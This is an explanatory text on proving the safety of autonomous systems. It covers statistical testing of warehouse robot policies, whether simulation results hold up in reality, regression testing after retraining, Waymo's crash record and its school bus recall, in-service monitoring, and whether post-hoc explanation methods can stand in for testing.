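Most hours in a warehouse are uneventful, so testers can save a lot of time by staging the difficult cases. Suppose a picker is crouching in one close pass out of 1,000, and the steering policy misses one crouching picker in 200. That is one miss per 200,000 close passes, half the rate the safety case allows. By the failure-free rule, 600 crouching passes without a miss would rule out a miss rate as high as one in 200. Normal operation would take two years to produce that many, but a test team could stage them with a dummy in a few weeks.

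The saving depends on knowing how often pickers crouch. If they actually crouch in one pass out of 100, the same 600 tests can only rule out miss rates above one per 20,000 passes, five times the allowed rate. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly uses a separate failure probability for each type of driving situation. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, instead assume that testing covers the operating domain evenly, and warn that favouring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. A team under pressure is likely to test the main aisle far more than the loading bay.

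Simulators can use *importance sampling*, which generates dangerous situations more often than they really occur and gives each failure less weight to compensate. If crouching pickers appear in half of the simulated passes instead of one in 1,000, each failure involving one counts as 1/500 of a failure. This method depends on accurate estimates of how often these situations really occur.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately, for example with a program that adjusts the lighting, the picker's position and the robot's load until the robot makes a mistake. This is probably the fastest way to find something to fix, but it does not measure how often the robot fails in use. Twenty failures found this way could all involve a combination of conditions that occurs once in a century. If the search finds nothing, the robot may be reliable or the search may be weak. Engineers can test the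 search by planting a few known faults and seeing whether it finds them.

### Whether simulated results count

Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but their value depends on how closely the simulator's failures match real ones. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) measured this for five AI systems that controlled a low-cost robot arm. Each system attempted the same 45 table layouts in simulation and on the real arm, with tasks such as putting objects in a bin or placing one between two others. One system used a language model to plan the movements and Galaxea 0.5 to do the grasping.

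| System | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real arm | Real ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 7 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 2.3 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 15 of 45 | 21 of 45 | 1.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20 of 45 | 34 of 45 | 1.7 |
| π0.5 | 23 of 45 | 37 of 45 | 1.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 34 of 45 | 38 of 45 | 1.1 |

The simulator ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how often each one failed. The size of the error varied too much between systems for a single correction factor to work, although 45 trials per system allow only a rough estimate of each error. One cause was that the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

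Simulated success rates can be lower than real ones, so Hickok's recommendation to treat them as an upper bound does not hold for every simulator. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in all of its real trials but only 34% of its simulated ones. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulation correctly ranked two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

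Even a simulator's ranking of policies is not always reliable. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 between simulated and real rankings of five policies. If there were no ties, the simulator put two of the ten pairs in the wrong order. A good ranking can help a manufacturer choose between policies, but the safety case requires the failure rate itself.

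*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) calls for validating simulators with paired simulated and real measurements instead of relying on visual realism. The person or program that judges the outcomes also needs checking, particularly when a learned model generates the simulation as video. Wan and colleagues warn that such a video can show a task succeeding when the real robot would have failed.

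Running more simulations does not remove a simulator's bias. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 200 random starting positions to narrow its confidence intervals, but a narrow interval can still be centred on the wrong value. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) deals with this by combining many simulated trials with a smaller number of real ones. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated close passes. The testers repeat 200 of those passes with the real robot and a dummy, and the robot fails in eight of them, compared with four in simulation. They would add the difference of 2 percentage points and estimate the real failure rate at 4%, with a confidence interval that allows for the small number of real trials.

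Comparing the simulator with the real robot in paired trials works well for common failures, but the trials would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 100,000 passes, such as missing a person. If 1,000 paired trials produced no disagreements, the failure-free rule would show only that the simulator and the real robot disagree in less than 0.3% of passes. That limit is 300 times the failure rate the manufacturer is trying to prove.

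The manufacturer could not prove the overall miss rate with the simulator alone. It could use the simulator for specific situations where failures are common enough to check, such as crouching pickers in poor light, and combine the results with measurements of how often those situations occur. The simulated pickers also have to move like real ones. If they always step aside for the robots, the simulator will produce few collisions, however accurately it models the cameras and brakes.

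### After the policy is retrained

All these calculations apply to one fixed version of the software. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a change that fixes one failure may cause another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to be sure that a fix has introduced no new fault except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

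Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to calculate how much of the old evidence still counts, given the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million new miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. For the warehouse's limit and prior, the same formula gives about ten months of new testing at 99% confidence and eight years at 80%.

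The new version needs eight years, compared with 3.1 for the original, because the original's assessment started with 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal. The new version's assessment starts only with the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the original. If engineers can make the stronger claim directly for the new version, for example because the same scanner and brake protect people, they may do better to assess it from scratch.

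Frequent updates can make this kind of evidence impossible to collect. If the supplier retrains the policy every month, each version runs for only 20,000 robot-hours. A month without a collision rules out only rates above 150 per million robot-hours, while the limit is one per million. Zhao and colleagues warn that individual updates can make a system less reliable even while the average improves, so a good trend across versions does not solve the problem.

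Evidence about unchanged barriers, such as the brake's stopping distances, mostly remains valid. The claim that the scanner and brake prevent two-thirds of the injuries from missed detections is an exception, because it depends on whom the policy misses. For example, a new policy might detect nearly everyone in dark clothing, whom the scanner would have caught anyway, but still miss people behind trolleys. It would miss fewer people overall, but the scanner would catch a smaller share of them. The testers therefore have to repeat the trials with people the new policy misses.

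*Regression tests* of the policy itself repeat earlier tests to check whether anything has become worse. They should include every known failure and the hardest staged scenarios. Comparing total scores is not enough, because two versions could each fail ten of 3,000 scenarios with no failure in common. The useful number is how many scenarios the old version passed and the new one fails. If there are none in 3,000 representative scenarios, the failure-free rule excludes a rate of one new failure in 1,000. Some scenarios must be new each time, because a policy trained on past failures will pass a test made of them.

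Engineers can also feed recorded sensor data to both versions and examine the moments when their commands differ. This finds changes in behaviour with little effort, but the recording is accurate only up to the first different command. If the old version braked and the new one would have continued, the recording cannot show what the picker would have done next. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for safety monitors, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers then have to simulate the alternative, and the result again depends on the simulator.

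A new allocation policy can also undermine the test results for an unchanged steering policy. Besides changing the number of close passes, it may send robots through the loading bay instead of the main aisle, which changes the mix of situations in which the steering policy has to detect someone. Before reusing the old results, the operator should compare the number and locations of close passes under the new policy with those in the original test. If the new policy doubles the share of passes in which someone is crouching, misses of crouching pickers will double too, even though every test result is still correct.

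## What records from deployed systems show

A system in service accumulates operating hours much faster than any test programme, and those hours come from real use. Driverless cars have the largest public record of this kind. Most of it comes from Waymo, because other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

On its safety website, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes on those miles, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer crashes. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's published figures.

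| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The pedestrian figures are the most relevant to a warehouse, where the people at risk are on foot. Rear-end crashes, which account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, fell least, by 48%. In most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless cars from several operators and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. A warehouse robot that brakes suddenly could likewise be safe for the people ahead of it but trip a picker pushing a trolley behind it.

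### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the counties where it operates, using police records for human crashes and official estimates for human mileage. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo car adds only one to Waymo's. American police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to the human rate, as it is.

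Waymo then adjusts the human rate for location, because taxis may spend more time on busy streets than other cars do. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and five in its centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 1.8 per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, its rate should be compared with 3.8, the rate human drivers would have if they divided their miles the same way.

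The next correction is for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Every 68 reported crashes therefore represent about 100 real ones, so the correction raises the human rate by 47%. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

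Waymo also publishes 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance. A fleet that had three serious crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over the same distance, which is 85% to 99% fewer than the 58 expected. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so it does not allow for errors in the corrections above.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, applied the same methods to the first 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. It reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. Waymo's figure for the reduction in serious-injury crashes later rose to 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271.3 million.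 This is weak evidence that the cars are getting safer, because each figure includes all the earlier miles and serious-injury crashes are so few that two more would lower the latest figure to 91%.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Its comparison covers only surface streets, so it is not yet evidence about freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare and will report them separately when it has enough. Surface streets also differ, and Waymo says its location adjustment accounts for most of these differences, but it acknowledges that human mileage data are too coarse to adjust for the time of day.

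The location adjustment can change the result a great deal. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated that human drivers in the San Francisco urban area had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87, so most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the location adjustment and from differences in the area covered. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 64% below 1.87. Adjusting for location is reasonable, since a taxi fleet does not drive where the average car does, but the size of the calculated reduction depends heavily on the adjustment method.

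Critics also object to using an average human driver as the benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) set a higher standard, a "nominal safe driver". Waymo replies that its public figures measure how its cars change the present level of safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the figure for recent models still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

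Waymo's record also looks better because some of its cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that people were injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars also can't explain the drop in injured pedestrians.

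One objection to the main study is that Waymo's own researchers chose the methods and wrote it. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes, and that it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did their own analysis. They read descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They found no sign of a reduction in crashes with cyclists, but Waymo had only three of those.

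This is good evidence that the overall reduction does not depend on Waymo's methods, but Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions written by the operators. Jang had a language model read such descriptions to test how much they can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognized this in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same descriptions.

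### What 271.3 million miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Data from Teoh and colleagues help show how close that mileage is to enough. Human drivers in the cities they studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

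The table gives the highest fatal crash rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. It extends the reasoning behind the failure-free rule for testing to allow for a few crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | At least 50% lower |
| 1 | 1.7 | At least 21% lower |
| 2 | 2.3 | Up to 5% higher |
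| 3 | 2.9 | Up to 30% higher |

With two fatal crashes, the record could no longer show that the fleet had a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Yet a fleet whose true rate was 80% below the human one would still have about a one in three chance of at least two fatal crashes over this distance, including crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's mileage is therefore just becoming large enough to provide evidence about deaths, and only if there have been almost none.

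Pooling all the miles is also a problem because they come from many versions of the software. Waymo defends pooling as normal practice in vehicle safety research, since dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. But a new version with a serious fault could drive for months without noticeably changing the total.

### The school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The cars hit nobody, so crash rates do not include these incidents.

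In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gives its account of why its cars sometimes drove on while a school bus was still loading. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

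On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car doing this the same month. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a change that gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

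The Austin school district's own records listed 19 violations in which Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The district's count had reached 24 by January 2026, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

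One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Fixing the driving software alone could not prevent that mistake. Warehouses that let a remote supervisor clear a stopped robot to move need to monitor the supervisor's decisions too.

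On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, although the agency did not publish the number. Waymo responded that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

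The fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's inquiry came almost a year after it. If the fix had changed nothing, about four in five incidents would have happened after it, even allowing for the summer holidays. NHTSA's "majority" could therefore mean a large improvement or none at all. The absence of citations is also hard to interpret, because the first known incident did not lead to one. Settling the question would require published figures for incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix.

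Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Austin and 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. Both figures can be right even if the cars have a dangerous fault around children, because aggregate crash figures may not reveal it. The 24 illegal passes without a collision also don't prove that passing was safe, since they rule out only a collision rate above about one in eight passes.

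Comparing the cars with human drivers would not have helped much either. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, so Waymo's cars may well have broken this rule less often than people do. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates and still recalled the software.

### Monitoring in service

To find faults before they cause injuries, operators can track *leading indicators*, which are events that happen more often than injuries and give earlier warning. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are much more common than severe ones, so 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends also counting near misses and interventions by human supervisors.

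Suppose the robots in the example warehouse brake hard in one close pass out of 1,000, or about 25 times a month. An alarm set to go off at 40 hard stops in a month would go off by chance about once in 24 years. If the rate of hard stops doubled, the alarm would have a 93% chance of going off within a month. The robots miss only about three people a year, so it could take years to detect a doubling of the miss rate from the misses alone.

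Records of hard stops are useful only if the operator knows what caused the stops. A robot does not brake for a picker it fails to detect, so worse detection could reduce the number of hard stops and make the fleet look safer. Engineers can find the missed pickers by comparing the robots' logs with the radio-tag records from the safety case.

Gradual changes, or *drift*, are harder to notice. New packaging, darker winter clothing or pickers who have stopped giving way to robots could raise hard stops by 20%, from 25 a month to 30. The alarm at 40 would usually not go off. Over a year, the total would be about 360 instead of 300, and chance typically moves a yearly total of 300 by only about 17. The operator should check long-run totals as well as monthly ones, and separate them by aisle and software version, because hard stops could double at the loading bay without much effect on the warehouse's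 total.

Alarms also need a planned response. Waymo took 38 days from the first known school bus incident to decide on its fix, and another 18 to finish installing it. Its cars kept driving at school times in the meantime, although Waymo has restricted its service for other faults. NHTSA describes a 2026 recall of software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In another 2026 recall, for cars that could drive into floodwater, it tightened its weather limits.

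A warehouse could set its limits in advance, when nobody is under pressure to fill late orders. These are invented examples.

| Indicator | Alarm level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Close passes, from the radio tags | More than 50 an hour, averaged over a week | Limit the number of robots in each aisle and review the allocation policy |
| Hard stops | 40 in a month | Halve the robots' speed where the stops occur, and investigate |
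| Close passes in which the robot did not detect the person | Two in a month | Return to the previous software version |
| Contact with a person | One | Stop the robots in that area until engineers have replayed the incident |

Regulators need incident reports to find problems that an operator has missed or played down. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The requirement did not cover the school bus incidents, because driving past a bus without hitting anything is not a crash. A similar rule for warehouses would have to include some near misses, such as a robot passing within half a metre of a person it has not detected.

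### What a public record for warehouses would need

No comparable public record exists for robots in warehouses and factories. The Waymo comparison relies on police records of human crashes, official estimates of how far people drive, mandatory crash reports, and mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Warehouses are private, and nobody outside the company counts close passes or robot-hours. The European rules on recording safety decisions will not change this, because they provide for disclosure to authorities, not to the public. Employers record injuries, but injury counts cannot show whether one system is safer than another without a measure of exposure, such as robot-hours.

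Teoh and colleagues list improvements to the road data that would also suit warehouses. They want one record per incident (they had to reduce 1,692 crash reports to 977 separate crashes), standard codes for damage and injury, a record of the mode of operation just before impact, and compulsory reporting of mileage by month and place. A warehouse record would also need the versions of the steering and allocation policies.

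Mileage would be a poor measure of exposure in a warehouse. A company could halve its injuries per robot-hour by running the robots twice as long and scheduling the extra hours at night, when the aisles are empty. Independent counts of close passes and of the hours people spend in shared aisles would be better. The severity codes would also have to describe what happened to the person, because other measures can mislead. Jang reports that in 791 of the driverless car crashes, only the driverless car needed towing, largely because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself. A warehouse that removes a robot for inspection after every bump would likewise appear to have many serious incidents.

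Collision records would still omit the strain and fatigue that an allocation policy can cause, so sites would also need to record each worker's pace, lifting totals, and injuries that develop over months. Warehouses that use forklifts would need to collect the same data to provide a human benchmark. At the rates assumed earlier, 100 warehouses like the example would have about three serious injuries a year with robots and five with forklifts. If every site shared its data and the forklift rate were already known exactly, it would take about four years to show that the robots were safer.

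## Whether testing and monitoring can replace explanation

The substitution thesis holds that an automated system can work near people if it has performed well enough in tests and in service, even if nobody can explain its decisions. For example, anyone can count a Waymo car's crashes without knowing why the car chose a particular lane. If it crashes rarely enough over enough miles, explaining each decision may seem unnecessary.

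### The case for relying on the record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that opaque AI resembles the rest of medicine in this respect. *“Just” Accuracy?* quotes him calling many medical decisions "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", and reports that he cares most about accuracy backed by empirical evidence. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward uses of black-box AI, but treats London's argument as the best objection to that advice.

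A convincing but wrong theory can also do harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. A robot maker could be just as wrong about why its robots avoid people, however plausible its explanation, and only a test would reveal the error.

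People also trust human experts without a full account of their reasons. A forklift driver cannot say exactly how she judged a gap, and the reason she gives afterwards may not be what guided her. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), cites an interview with an expert with a background in neuroscience, who argued that explanation requirements for AI therefore set a standard no human could meet.

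Insisting on explanations could cause injuries. Suppose the example warehouse can choose between two person detectors, an opaque one that misses one person per 100,000 close passes and an explainable one that misses three. The explainable detector would miss nine people a year instead of three. Some critics say that preferring interpretable medical AI even when it is less accurate may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to this charge.

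The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and patients' bodies are broadly similar. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the objection that a learned model's trial results may not transfer even to another hospital in the same city, because its performance can drop sharply when the data change. *Stop comparing spells* adds that black boxes "fail silently", so the drop may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. A simple model can also fail in a new building, but an engineer who can read it might notice beforehand that it relies on something the building lacks.

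The comparison with human experts has a different weakness. Forklift drivers differ, so one driver's bad habit affects one forklift. The 40 robots in the example warehouse all run the same steering policy, so if one cannot recognise a person behind a trolley, none of them can. A manager can also warn a driver about a new hazard in one sentence, whereas correcting the robots may require retraining, after which much of the earlier safety evidence no longer applies.

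### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that we don't have to choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate model that people can understand. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to help predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

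An algorithm called CORELS produced those rules. It searches for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The constant λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but CORELS finished it in under a minute for the Broward County data.

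Interpreting a model can also help make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require suppliers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

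Most of this evidence comes from structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is much harder to define. Her argument is therefore fairly weak when applied to a steering policy that has to recognise a crouching picker in a camera image.

Rudin's argument is stronger against the allocation policy, whose inputs are quantities such as orders, distances, battery levels and lifting totals. But her examples are separate predictions about people or equipment, while the allocation policy makes a long series of connected decisions for a whole fleet. Her weaker proposal would be a good way to measure how much the opaque policy improves performance. The supplier could run a readable, rule-based scheduler on the same simulated orders as the learned policy. If the learned policy filled only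 1% more orders, it would be hard to justify using a policy nobody can inspect. The decision would be harder if it filled 20% more.

### Explanations made afterwards

If the supplier keeps the opaque policy, engineers can still try to explain its decisions afterwards. The usual *post-hoc* methods include the following.

- A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that engineers train to copy the policy's outputs.
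- Feature-importance methods give each input a score for its contribution to a decision.
- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result.
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the decision, such as "the robot would have kept its job if its battery had been above 30%".

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the policy computed. Rudin argues that a surrogate can never be completely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the policy 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation the other 10%, and users may not know which explanations are wrong.

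Rudin's argument is a good one against surrogates for a whole policy, but a narrower claim about one decision can be exactly true. Rudin also says that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box, but independent evidence can give them reason to trust it. For example, a person detector's measured miss rate does not depend on how good its saliency maps are.

A surrogate can also predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may use only factors that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. In the warehouse, a surrogate might attribute a picker's heavy jobs to her night shifts when the allocation policy was responding to low robot batteries, which are more common at night. A manager who relied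 on the surrogate would change the rota instead of adding the chargers the warehouse needed.

Feature-importance scores can mislead even when the calculation is correct. Suppose a steering policy slows a robot by 0.6 metres a second if a picker is near and the aisle is narrow, but not at all if only one of these is true. SHAP, a popular method, starts from a reference situation, here an empty wide aisle. It adds the two factors in each order and averages the change each one makes. The factor added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.6, so both score 0.3, even though neither slows the robot on its own.

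A second policy might slow the robot by 0.3 for a picker and by another 0.3 for a narrow aisle. SHAP would give it the same scores as the first policy. But in a wide aisle, only the second policy slows the robot for a picker.

Saliency maps leave out even more. In Rudin's example, the maps for a picture of a dog look almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision. Language models produce the most readable explanations, but *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) warns that these can sound authoritative and still be wrong.

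In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want explanations to pass tests of faithfulness and stability. One such test is to change the factor the explanation names and run the policy again. Engineers could take 500 reassignments that an explanation attributes to low batteries and replay each with a full battery. The explanation would be useful if 490 of the reassignments disappeared, but wrong more often than right if only 200 did.

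*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of a system and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. An employer can measure whether they do so in a particular workplace by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations.

### Finding faults and moving to new conditions

Explanations improve safety most clearly during development. Suppose the steering policy detects people mostly by their high-visibility vests. It misses one in 50 people without a vest, and such people appear in one close pass out of 1,000. That means six misses a year, twice the number the safety case allows, but the first would take about two months on average to appear. If a saliency map highlighted only the vests, an engineer might test the robot with a dummy that has no vest. In 200 passes by the dummy, the engineer would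 have a 98% chance of seeing at least one miss.

The test settles the question here, and the explanation mainly saves time by suggesting what to test. Enough varied testing could have found the same fault without the saliency map. If the map had been wrong, the engineer would have wasted a day, but no one would have been less safe.

Safety engineers also want explanations because these systems lack a specification of what they should do. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) says opacity makes this problem worse. Testers can count only the failures that somebody has defined, and a policy can score well on a test that measures the wrong thing.

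A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. The asthma patients in its data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. A policy for allocating warehouse work, trained on injury records, could similarly learn that the aisle with the heaviest goods is safe if managers had always sent the strongest pickers there.

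A supporter of the substitution thesis can rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the network on the decision it wanted to make. But a test that sent asthma patients home could have killed some of them. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem before any patients were sent home.

The interviews by Fresz and colleagues support using explanations for this kind of work, but not relying on them for approval. The researchers interviewed 15 people with knowledge of both certification and explainable AI between January and March 2024. They recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and all 15 came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Two coders sorted the interviewees' statements into themes.

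Interviewees described successful uses of explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand data. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification, while others wanted to include them as a small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal proofs. Almost all thought explainability could not really be measured, or at least not without user studies.

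Two interviewees also raised a practical problem. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but assume that the evidence is correct. A post-hoc explanation may be false even if the manufacturer is honest, so someone would have to check how it was produced. The fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, so the study cannot show how common these opinions are, but this problem is real regardless of how many experts mention it.

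A good record is least useful when the operator wants to use the policy in conditions that the record does not cover. A million close passes in daylight show little about a night shift with half the lights off. Post-hoc explanations do not solve this problem, because they describe decisions the policy has already made. A saliency map may show that the policy relied on people's outlines in daylight, but the policy may rely on something else in the dark. The operator has to test the policy in the new conditions or keep the robots out of them. Barriers are easier to transfer because engineers understand why they work. For example, engineers can calculate the braking distance on a new floor from its friction, then confirm it with a few test stops.

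### Investigating accidents

Investigators need to know what to change after an accident, and they cannot learn this from a crash count. Waymo learned from monitoring that its cars were passing school buses illegally, but it could design a fix only after engineers found out why.

Investigators can often find what caused a neural network's decision by experiment, without understanding the network's weights. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, call neural networks "glass boxes" because anyone with access can reproduce every calculation, even though nobody can follow them all. An investigator can therefore replay a recorded decision with one part of the scene changed.

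*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a systematic method. It simulates a car that crashes on a track full of obstacles, then reruns the simulation with different combinations of obstacles removed. A *sufficient* explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A *necessary* explanation is a set whose removal prevents the crash. Neither set may include an obstacle that could be left out.

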